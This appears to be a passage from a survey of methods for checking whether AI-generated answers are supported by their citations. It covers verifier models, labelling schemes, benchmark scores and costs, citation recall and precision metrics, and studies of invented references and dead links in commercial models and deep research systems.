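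The other verifier was Jev, one of several "decision models" that companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of possible answers and returns one of those answers with a probability, without writing any text. It can answer many kinds of questions, like a general language model, but its output is closer to an entailment model's.

Some systems combine several judges. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system they sell, which breaks a claim into parts and asks two decision models about each part. Unless both are highly confident that the claim is supported, the system also consults a general frontier model (one of the most capable available). A fixed formula combines the answers, starting from even odds, and counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree on it. The system stores every answer so that a reviewer can trace how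 it reached a verdict.

### Which labels a verifier can give

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. LLM-AggreFact, the main benchmark for verifiers, uses it, as does AttributionBench, a collection of 17,816 examples. Under this scheme, a passage that contradicts the claim gets the same label as one about another subject.

AttrScore, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels a claim attributable if the passage supports it, contradictory if the passage conflicts with it, and extrapolatory if the passage doesn't contain enough information to decide. It has no label for a claim that is only partly supported.

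Hu and colleagues added one in their benchmark, CAQA:

- **Supportive:** the evidence contains facts that fully support the answer.
- **Partially supportive:** some of the facts needed to infer the answer are missing.
- **Contradictory:** the facts in the evidence lead to a different answer.
- **Irrelevant:** no facts in the evidence help to infer the answer.

In one example of partial support, an answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film "10 Things I Hate About You". The cited text lists Ledger among the film's stars but doesn't mention his role.

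Adding more labels does not settle how much a verifier may infer. Source [1] supports the claim "7.5% of people on drug X stopped because of dizziness" only if the verifier may divide nine by 120. It supports "The trial lasted nearly three months" only if the verifier may use the common knowledge that 12 weeks is nearly three months. The source contains all the facts about the trial that these claims need, so a verifier that may take these steps should give the most favourable label in any of the schemes, while one that may not would choose "not supported" or "extrapolatory". CAQA's definitions fit this case poorly because the source lacks a calculation or general knowledge, not a fact about the trial.

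The schemes differ more clearly when a claim needs two passages. Suppose an answer refers to drug X by a brand name, and only a second page explains that the two names refer to the same drug. A verifier that sees only source [1] should label the claim "not supported" under the two-label scheme, "extrapolatory" under AttrScore's and "partially supportive" under CAQA's. If the answer cites both pages, the verifier has to read them together. MiniCheck requires one document to support the whole claim, so the claim would fail unless the evaluator first joined the pages into one text.

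CAQA tests such combinations. Hu and colleagues started with questions whose answers follow from known facts in a database. They created the three faulty types of evidence by deleting a necessary fact, changing the answer or substituting unrelated facts. ChatGPT then turned the facts into prose. The benchmark has 161,174 examples. They measured performance with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a label's cases that the verifier finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. GPT-4, given no worked examples, scored 0.69 when one citation was enough but 0.45 when it had to follow a chain of facts across several.

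Partial support was the hardest label to recognise. Among models without special training, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.46, or 0.52 with worked examples. Verifiers often labelled partial support as full support, apparently because the answer and the citation shared key words. Models trained on CAQA scored above 0.90 for this label but did worse on other data. One of them, Vicuna 13B, fell from 0.92 to 0.24 on 215 answers that Hu and colleagues had labelled by hand. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

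CAQA leaves out arithmetic, reasoning about time and specialist knowledge. Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with the answer "England last made the quarterfinals in 1990". According to the cited text, England came fourth in 2018 and reached the semi-finals in 1990. A team must play a quarter-final to come fourth, so the text contradicts the answer. A verifier without this knowledge may accept the answer because "1990" appears in both texts.

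### Strict and lenient instructions

The instruction can change a verdict even when the claim, the passage and the labels stay the same. Suppose a lenient instruction tells the judge to accept a claim if the passage contains its main point, and to ignore missing detail. A strict one uses Do Rosario and Atef's reasons for rejection. A judge that followed each instruction closely would reach these verdicts on two sentences from the drug X answer:

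| Sentence | Lenient instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| (1) "Drug X lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg" | Supported: the drug, the effect and the number all match. | Not supported: the 6 mmHg is the difference from placebo over 12 weeks in people over 65 with mild hypertension, but the sentence has no such limits. |
| (3) "It also slows kidney disease" | Supported: the source links the drug to slower kidney disease. | Not supported: the source only suggests that the drug may have this effect. |

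The verdicts change because the two instructions have different rules for details that a claim omits. The lenient instruction allows a claim to omit the conditions of the trial and the word "may". The strict instruction rejects a claim that omits them, because the omission makes it broader or more certain than the source. Sentence (2) passes and sentence (4) fails under both instructions, but the other two pass only under the lenient one, so the share of supported sentences falls from three in four to one in four.

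An instruction of intermediate strictness could lead judges to accept one sentence and reject the other. Under the "according to" test from AIS, many readers would accept "According to source [1], drug X lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg" as a rough summary. Fewer would accept "According to source [1], drug X slows kidney disease", because that effect appears in the source only as a suggestion. Even the strict instruction requires some judgment, because the judge has to decide which missing parts are "materially important".

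Changing the model can also make the check stricter, even if the instruction stays the same. Hobbs and Hinson gave the three models in their system identical instructions and tested each on 2,992 claims. Averaged over the benchmark's datasets, one decision model accepted 89.5% of the supported claims and caught 67.8% of the unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%.

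Greater strictness can also lead a system to reject supported claims. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia with their citations, the combined system accepted only 71% of the supported claims. In a sample of its errors there, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or withheld approval because a trivial detail was missing. An AI system sorted these errors and no person checked the sorting, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

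### How accurate verifiers are

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims, most of them written by language models. Verifiers receive the right document with each claim, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can find it.

Since 78% of the test claims are supported, a verifier that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A verifier that accepted everything would score 50% on this measure. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on each dataset.

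| Verifier | How it works | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE's model | Entailment, 11 billion parameters | 61.0% |
| SummaC (zero-shot version) | Entailment with windows, 60 million | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | Small specialised model, 355 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | Trained on synthetic examples, 770 million | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 75.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Trained on synthetic examples, 7 billion | 77.4% |
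| Qwen3-32B | General language model, 32 billion | 77.6% |
| ThinknCheck | Trained to reason before answering, 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |

The first five scores come from *MiniCheck*, which used the original ten datasets, so they are not exactly comparable with the rest. The score for Qwen3-32B comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small verifiers that reason. Hobbs and Hinson report the last two scores. Nimble had the highest average on the public leaderboard in November 2026.

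The best systems have therefore gained only about four points since GPT-4's result in 2024. The 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. Combining three models was also not clearly better than using the best one alone. On the 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0% and its frontier model alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

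The averages cover datasets with very different scores. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, a set of claims from models' step-by-step reasoning, but around 60% on ExpertQA, which has questions written by experts. GPT-4 had already scored 59% on ExpertQA in 2024. Faulty labels in the benchmark may partly explain why scores there have barely improved.

A model can miss unsupported claims when it judges a multi-sentence news summary as a whole. On the AggreFact-CNN dataset, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims this way. The combined system caught 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time.

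A model sometimes judges support better if it reasons before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that its model scored 78.1% with reasoning and 57.5% without it. Telling the untrained base model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%, so the benefit came from training on examples of reasoning. But the original MiniCheck, which is smaller than ThinknCheck, scored 74.7% without writing out its reasoning. ThinknCheck's low score of 57.5% is therefore probably due more to how that model learned the task than to a general need for reasoning.

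ThinknCheck had a larger advantage on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where it scored 64.7% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than accepting every claim. A good average on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check citations to research papers.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps frontier models judge support. Do Rosario and Atef ran Astra at low and high reasoning effort and found a difference of only 0.3 points. But they told the model not to write out its reasoning in the reply, and even at high effort it typically used only 21 tokens (word fragments) of internal reasoning. Their result does not show how well Astra would judge if it could reason at length.

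### What small and large verifiers cost

Cost matters because a long answer may contain dozens of claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. In the MiniCheck study, checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the best MiniCheck model, whose accuracy was less than a point lower.

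Frontier models have improved greatly since then, but the gap in cost remains. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Do Rosario and Atef found that Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev, which cost about five cents. Astra's cost per claim was about the same as GPT-4's in 2024. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%. With so few claims, the true difference could be around five points in either model's favor. The sample also seems to have been harder than the full test set, on which Jev scores 78.7%.

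Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, so the two models have almost equal balanced accuracy. Astra is the better verifier for someone who wants to keep unsupported statements from reaching readers, but someone who has to review every rejected claim by hand might prefer Jev.

It is cheaper to accept Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and send only the remaining claims to Astra. In Do Rosario and Atef's simulation, this gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% for $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of the cost of using Astra for every claim. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was of little use in choosing which claims to send. The combination also approved 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra did alone.

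Agreement between two cheap models may be a better guide. For 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total in Hobbs and Hinson's test, both decision models were highly confident that the source supported the claim, and they were right 98.7% of the time. The other four-fifths still needed the more expensive model.

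## Turning verdicts into scores

A long cited report can produce hundreds of verdicts, so evaluators summarise them in a few numbers. They first have to decide, for example, whether a sentence without a citation counts as a failure and whether a citation that supports half a sentence counts as a success.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures for answers with citations. Later methods use these measures or close variants.

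Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, counting only statements that need support. To measure it, Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, and their annotators apply the "according to" test from AIS to the sentence and all its citations together. Almost every sentence needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The exceptions include questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself.

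Recall alone would reward a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence. For citation precision (the share of citations that help to support their statement), the annotators therefore also judge whether each citation gives its sentence full, partial or no support. Precision is then

(*T*<sub>fs</sub> + *T*<sub>ps</sub>) / *N*

where *N* is the number of citations in the answer and *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number that fully support their sentence. *T*<sub>ps</sub> is the number of partially supporting citations that meet two conditions: the sentence's citations must fully support it when read together, and none of them may do so alone.

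Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a separate source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but both citations count because the two sources together support it. If the cholesterol source were missing, the sentence would be scored as unsupported and the remaining citation would not count. If a third source supported both benefits, only the citation to that source would count.

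Citation F1 combines the two measures through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with 100% recall and 20% precision would get an F1 of 33%, although the ordinary average is 60%.

The answer about drug X has four sentences and four citations, since sentence (3) has two. The strict and lenient judges described earlier would score it as follows:

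| Sentence | Citations | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg | [1] | Fails; no citation counts | Passes; [1] counts |
| (2) tested in 240 adults over 65 | [1] | Passes; [1] counts | Passes; [1] counts |
| (3) slows kidney disease | [1][2] | Fails; no citation counts | Passes; only [1] counts |
| (4) doctors prescribe it widely | none | Fails | Fails |
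| **Citation recall** | | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Citation precision** | | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Citation F1** | | 25% | 75% |

Source [1] does support part of sentence (1), but the strict judge gives no credit for that because the sentence as a whole fails.

### The automatic version in ALCE

Human annotation is slow and hard to repeat. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the annotators with TRUE's entailment model. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three datasets, which systems answer with citations to 100-word passages.

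Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the model finds that passages *P* entail statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. A statement with citations *C* has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the citation does not support the statement alone;
- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other citations support the statement without it.

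A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. In sentence (3), the lenient judge would find that source [1] supports the claim alone and that source [2], the page about prices, doesn't support it, so [2] is irrelevant. The drug X answer therefore gets the same scores under this rule as under the human one. A second source that fully supports a statement also gets a precision of 1, because Gao and colleagues think readers may value extra sources for important claims such as medical advice.

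The two rules can disagree when several citations each support part of a statement. Suppose the cycling sentence cites pages A and C, both on cardiovascular health, and page B on cholesterol. Liu and colleagues' rule counts all three. Under ALCE's rule, A is irrelevant because B and C are enough without it, and C is irrelevant because A and B are enough. Only B counts, so precision is 1/3, even though the sentence would no longer be fully supported after removing both A and C. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalises some partial support. They found no model that could recognise partial support reliably, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

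ALCE's automatic recall verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time, and its precision verdicts matched 77.6% of the time. Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. The automatic and human evaluations nevertheless ranked the three tested systems in the same order.

ALCE also tests writing an answer from memory and adding citations afterwards. On one dataset, ChatGPT's answers from memory contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, almost as many as the 40.4% it got with five retrieved passages. But when a search program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for answers written from the passages. The answers from memory were often correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage.

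### Scores that use other evidence

Some scores measure whether an outside source supports an answer's claims, regardless of what the answer cites. *FActScore* (2023) computes the share of an answer's claims that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports, then averages that share over the prompts the model answers. If the knowledge source confirmed that doctors prescribe drug X widely, sentence (4) would earn full credit despite having no citation. The useless citation to [2] would not lower the score.

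*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists its assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims are equally important, and the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. The strict and lenient verdicts on drug X show that the first assumption can fail. Because all claims have equal weight, an error about the number of patients lowers the score as much as an error about whether the drug slows kidney disease.

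FActScore has no penalty for leaving information out. SAFE, which also checks claims against Google Search results, adds one. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted its formula. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer with *n* claims, then:

- precision: *P* = *S* / *n*
- recall up to *K* claims: *R*<sub>K</sub> = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@*K* = 2*P* *R*<sub>K</sub> / (*P* + *R*<sub>K</sub>), or 0 if *S* = 0

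*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Recall here measures whether the answer contains enough supported information and has nothing to do with citations. Supported claims beyond *K* can't raise it.

The choice of *K* can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A makes four claims, all supported, and answer B makes 20 claims, of which 12 are supported. With *K* = 10, A has perfect precision but a recall of 0.4, so its F1@*K* is 0.57, while B's is 0.75. With *K* = 4, A's F1@*K* rises to 1 and B's stays at 0.75.

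Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims across all the models' answers to a given type of task. Adding wordier models to the comparison can therefore lower a brief model's score, even if its answers stay the same. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that this median does not reflect how many claims a complete answer should contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. It also objects that recall can exceed 1, but Song and colleagues' formula caps it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the F1 version as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, but describes *K* as the median number of *supported* claims, which would usually be lower.

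A low score of this kind does not always mean that an answer is false. In the VeriScore study, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The results for the rest were inconclusive, often because the pages didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

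Liu and colleagues used their measures to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Between late February and late March 2023, they gave each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers and also rated how helpful and informative each one seemed, from 1 to 5.

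On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The engines differed widely. The last column gives BLEU, a measure of shared wording between the answers' sentences and the cited text that supports them:

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
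| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

YouChat greatly lowers the average recall, which is 65.0% for the other three engines. All four products date from early 2023, so the figures are not estimates for current search engines.

Precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96, so the engines with more accurate citations tended to seem less useful. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat accurately cited statements it had copied about biological evolution, which were of little use as an answer.

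The four engines' averages alone reproduce the correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The link between copying and precision also depends heavily on Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai shared the least wording with its sources but had the highest precision.

ALCE gives more direct evidence that copying raises citation scores. Gao and colleagues tested a system that just returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but it gave only 18.9% of the expected short answers, less than half of ChatGPT's share. A system that returned the whole passage did better on correctness, at 35.1%, but its fluency score fell to 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

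### Abstention and length

A system can also improve its score by giving less complete answers. If the drug X answer consisted only of sentence (2), it would score 100% on recall, precision and F1 with either judge. The reader would learn who took part in the trial but not whether the drug worked.

Declining to answer can also raise a score if the score leaves out unanswered questions, as FActScore does. A model whose claims are 90% supported on easy prompts and 50% on an equal number of hard ones scores 70%, but it would score 90% if it declined all the hard ones. *FActScore* acknowledges this weakness. In the search engine audit, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries and the others declined fewer than 0.5%, but Liu and colleagues saw no sign that this had raised NeevaAI's scores.

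Google's FACTS suite shows how much the treatment of unanswered questions matters. In one of its tests, models answer short factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report both the share of all questions that a model answered correctly and the share of those it attempted:

| Model | Declined | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted |
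|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.9% | 57.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 16.0% | 49.6% |

GPT-5 scores below o3 when all questions count, but above it when only attempted questions count. The same change moves GPT-5 mini from second-to-last among 15 models to seventh. Counting all questions favors guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining, while a score based only on attempted questions favors cautious models, however many questions they leave unanswered.

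*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a study of citation quality, found that longer answers tended to have a larger share of uncited sentences (a correlation of 0.679). Evaluators therefore have to decide whether uncited sentences count toward the score. When they did, Llama-3-70b scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, at 0.909 to 0.898 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only sentences with citations counted, GPT-4o led by 0.949 to 0.926. Excluding uncited sentences also raised the score of LongCite-8B, a model trained to write cited answers, from 0.559 to 0.846.

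### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, another test in the FACTS suite, was designed to account for evasive answers. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. Answers don't have to include citations. A judge compares the whole answer with the document and rejects it if any informative claim lacks support. The score is the share of answers that pass.

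This is stricter than citation recall. If the two sources about drug X formed the document, sentence (4) would make the answer fail even with the lenient judge. Longer answers also have more chances to fail. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims would pass 82% of the time and one with 40 claims 45%.

Models could therefore score well by writing short, vague answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but the answer gives none of the reasons. A second check therefore counts an answer as inaccurate if it doesn't sufficiently address the request.

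In the first version, an answer failed this second check only if all three judges rejected it. The judges agreed with human labels on whether an answer was adequate only 67% to 70% of the time, so requiring a unanimous vote limited wrongful rejections but probably let many weak answers through. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash.

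The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the support score was the average of their scores. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to rate their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average in this study.

Version 2 kept the same requests but used two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly different instructions. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. On 320 answers with human labels, the new judges were right 76% and 72% of the time, which leaves considerable room for error in the scores. In the standings that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, before any of the models of 2026 appeared, these models did best:

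| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 61.8% |

Most of the 95% intervals are about two points either way, so the models in second to fourth place are effectively tied. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro led the FACTS suite overall but was behind Gemini 2.5 Pro here, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

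Both judges come from companies whose models fill the top four places. If each judge favoured its own company's models by about three points, those models' average scores across the two judges would rise by less than two points. That is much smaller than the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

### CiteEval's case against support alone

FACTS Grounding adds a check for usefulness but still judges the evidence only by whether it supports the answer. In *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues argue that support is a poor proxy for citation quality. In one of their examples, a statement about inertia cites the script of a science fiction film. The citation gets full marks because the script supports the statement, even if the system also retrieved a more credible physics book. Conversely, a citation that supports half a statement may get no credit, even when it is the best source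 available and still helps the reader.

They also object to penalising sentences that don't need to cite a retrieved source, such as a restatement of the user's question or a conclusion from earlier sentences. Some methods instead give these sentences full marks, which inflates the scores of long answers that contain many of them.

CiteEval therefore judges citations against everything the system retrieved. For 1,200 answers from four models, human annotators followed three steps:

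1. They decided whether each sentence came from the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the retrieved passages (87% of the total) went on to the next step.
2. They marked citations to delete because they were misleading, substandard or redundant, and sources to add because they supplied missing evidence, more detail or more credibility.
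3. They rated the sentence's citations from 1 to 5. An answer's score is the average over its rated sentences.

In sentence (3) of the drug X answer, an annotator would delete the citation to [2] and lower the rating. But sentence (4) would probably be excluded at the first step, because nothing in either source could have led to it and the model must have relied on its own knowledge. The sentence with the least evidence would then not count against the answer. This makes sense if the aim is to judge how well a system cited the material it had. Liu and colleagues' recall is more useful to a reader who wants to know how much of the answer is supported by a source, because it counts sentence (4) as a failure.

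An automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, uses GPT-4o for the same steps. One of its two rating methods is fitted to human ratings to determine how much each kind of edit lowers the score, and the penalty is larger for missing sources than for superfluous ones. Xu and colleagues found that CiteEval-Auto's scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.668 with the human ratings, compared with 0.223 for ALCE-style recall using TRUE's entailment model.

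A good part of that gap seems to come from the stronger model. LQAC, a method that also judges support but uses GPT-4o, reached 0.526 for recall. The remaining advantage is harder to interpret because CiteEval-Auto and the annotators followed the same rating guidelines, which should increase their agreement whether or not readers would judge citations the same way. Xu and colleagues note that studies are still needed on how citation quality affects users' trust and their ability to check answers.

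## Following citations to the sources they name

Each citation in ALCE points to a 100-word passage, but a citation such as [1] in a report written from the open web gives only a web address. The page may be long, behind a paywall or gone, and the citation may be meant to support one sentence or a whole paragraph. Before a verifier can check the citation, the evaluator has to decide which sentences it covers, open the page, and choose the text to compare them with.

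### Which sentences a citation covers

Suppose a report on drug X contains this paragraph:

> "Drug X was tested in 240 adults over 65. Doctors now prescribe it widely. It lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks [1]."

For each sentence, Liu and colleagues counted only the citations attached to it. The first two sentences have no citation, so only the last one passes and citation recall is one in three. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses backward attribution, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Source [1] then has to support all three sentences, and it supports the first and the last, so two in three pass.

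The middle sentence's fault also depends on which rule the evaluator uses. It lacks a citation under the first rule, but under backward attribution it has an unsupporting citation, meaning one to a real source that does not back the statement. If the writer meant [1] only for the last sentence, the evaluator has introduced this second fault by applying [1] to the middle sentence.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide from the meaning which citations belong to a sentence. In the example, the model would probably assign [1] to the first and last sentences and leave the middle one uncited. This is closer to how people read, but matching citations to sentences by content means partly judging whether the source supports the sentence, which is the verifier's task.

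Onweller and colleagues' parser uses no language model, so it gives the same result each time. It uses the report's formatting to find numbered references, footnotes and links, and it expands a range such as [1-3] into three citations. The judge then compares the claim with each source separately, which matters when a claim needs more than one source. Each page cited in Liu and colleagues' cycling sentence supports only one of the two benefits, so a judge given one page at a time should reject both citations.

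### Opening the page and choosing the text

Many websites block automated visitors. A program that requests a page from a journal publisher often receives the error code 403 (access forbidden), even though a person could open the page in a browser. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, received this code for 6.6% to 17.0% of links in one experiment, depending on the model. A check with an automated browser showed that 99.7% of such pages were live, so Rao and colleagues did not count them as broken. Onweller and colleagues did count blocked pages as failures, which penalises a report for citing journals.

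Hirsch and colleagues take the text from the log of the system's searches instead of revisiting the pages, so paywalls and later changes to a page make no difference. But outsiders rarely have such a log for a commercial product. The method also checks statements against the text the system retrieved, which may differ from what a reader finds after clicking the link.

Once the evaluator has the page, the judge may receive all of it, only the beginning, or the parts most similar to the claim. The full article on the drug X trial might run to several thousand words, with the figures on dizziness near the end. A judge given only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, could recognise the topic but would probably conclude that the article does not mention how many people stopped because of dizziness.

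### Sources that do not exist

The most basic failure is a citation to a work that does not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, prompted 10 commercial models for citations in four academic fields and looked up all 69,557 in three scholarly databases. Between 11.4% and 56.8% were invented, depending on the model. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an even wider range for 13 models, from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Hunyuan, and found that letting the models search online had no consistent effect. The rates vary so much between models that an average would mean little. A real work that is missing from the databases can also be miscounted as invented.

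Automatic checkers for invented references make many mistakes too. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, collected 3,356 references from real academic papers and checked them by hand. They labelled 467 as fake, a category that includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue. They also made a larger test set by altering correct references. The table compares GPT-5.2 with their own system, which searches the web and scholarly databases before it decides:

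| Checker | Test set | Fake references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Altered references | 2,284 of 2,500 | 0 of 3,586 |
| GPT-5.2 | References from papers | 366 of 467 | 1,379 of 2,889 |
| CiteAudit system | Altered references | 2,428 of 2,500 | 136 of 3,586 |
| CiteAudit system | References from papers | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the artificial set but almost half of those in the natural one. Yuan and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. One possible reason for the difference is that the real references in the artificial set came from clean bibliographic records, while people format references in many ways and leave details out.

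The CiteAudit system did much better, although its developers also built the test. A quarter of the references it flagged in the natural set were real, because real references greatly outnumber fake ones. A person would still have to check each flagged reference. Yuan and colleagues present the system as a way to judge whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, but these experiments test only whether the reference exists and its details are right.

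### Links that do not open

A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao and colleagues try to tell these apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call a dead link stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it has none.

They applied this to 10 systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research systems, in which one or more agents (language models that can use tools such as a search engine) search the web and write a long cited report. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both and cited the most links, 113 per question. For OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% were hallucinated, so about two-thirds of its failed links had once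 worked.

The hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report are best read as rough estimates, though the researchers call them conservative lower bounds. A real page that the archive never copied counts as hallucinated, which inflates the rates, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Other choices, such as leaving out blocked pages, may lower the rates.

Dead links are comparatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers. The share of links the tool identified as broken fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. For two of the models, the tool still could not classify about a fifth of the links, mostly because of paywalls, blocked access and timeouts. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

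### Working links that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, tested what a reader would find behind the working links. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. After the parser had paired claims with citations, they scored each pair in three ways:

- **Link Works:** the cited page opens and returns content.
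- **Relevant Content:** an LLM judge finds that the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact Check:** an LLM judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim, or is at least consistent with them. The pair fails if the page contradicts them, does not mention them or leaves the matter uncertain.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
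|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

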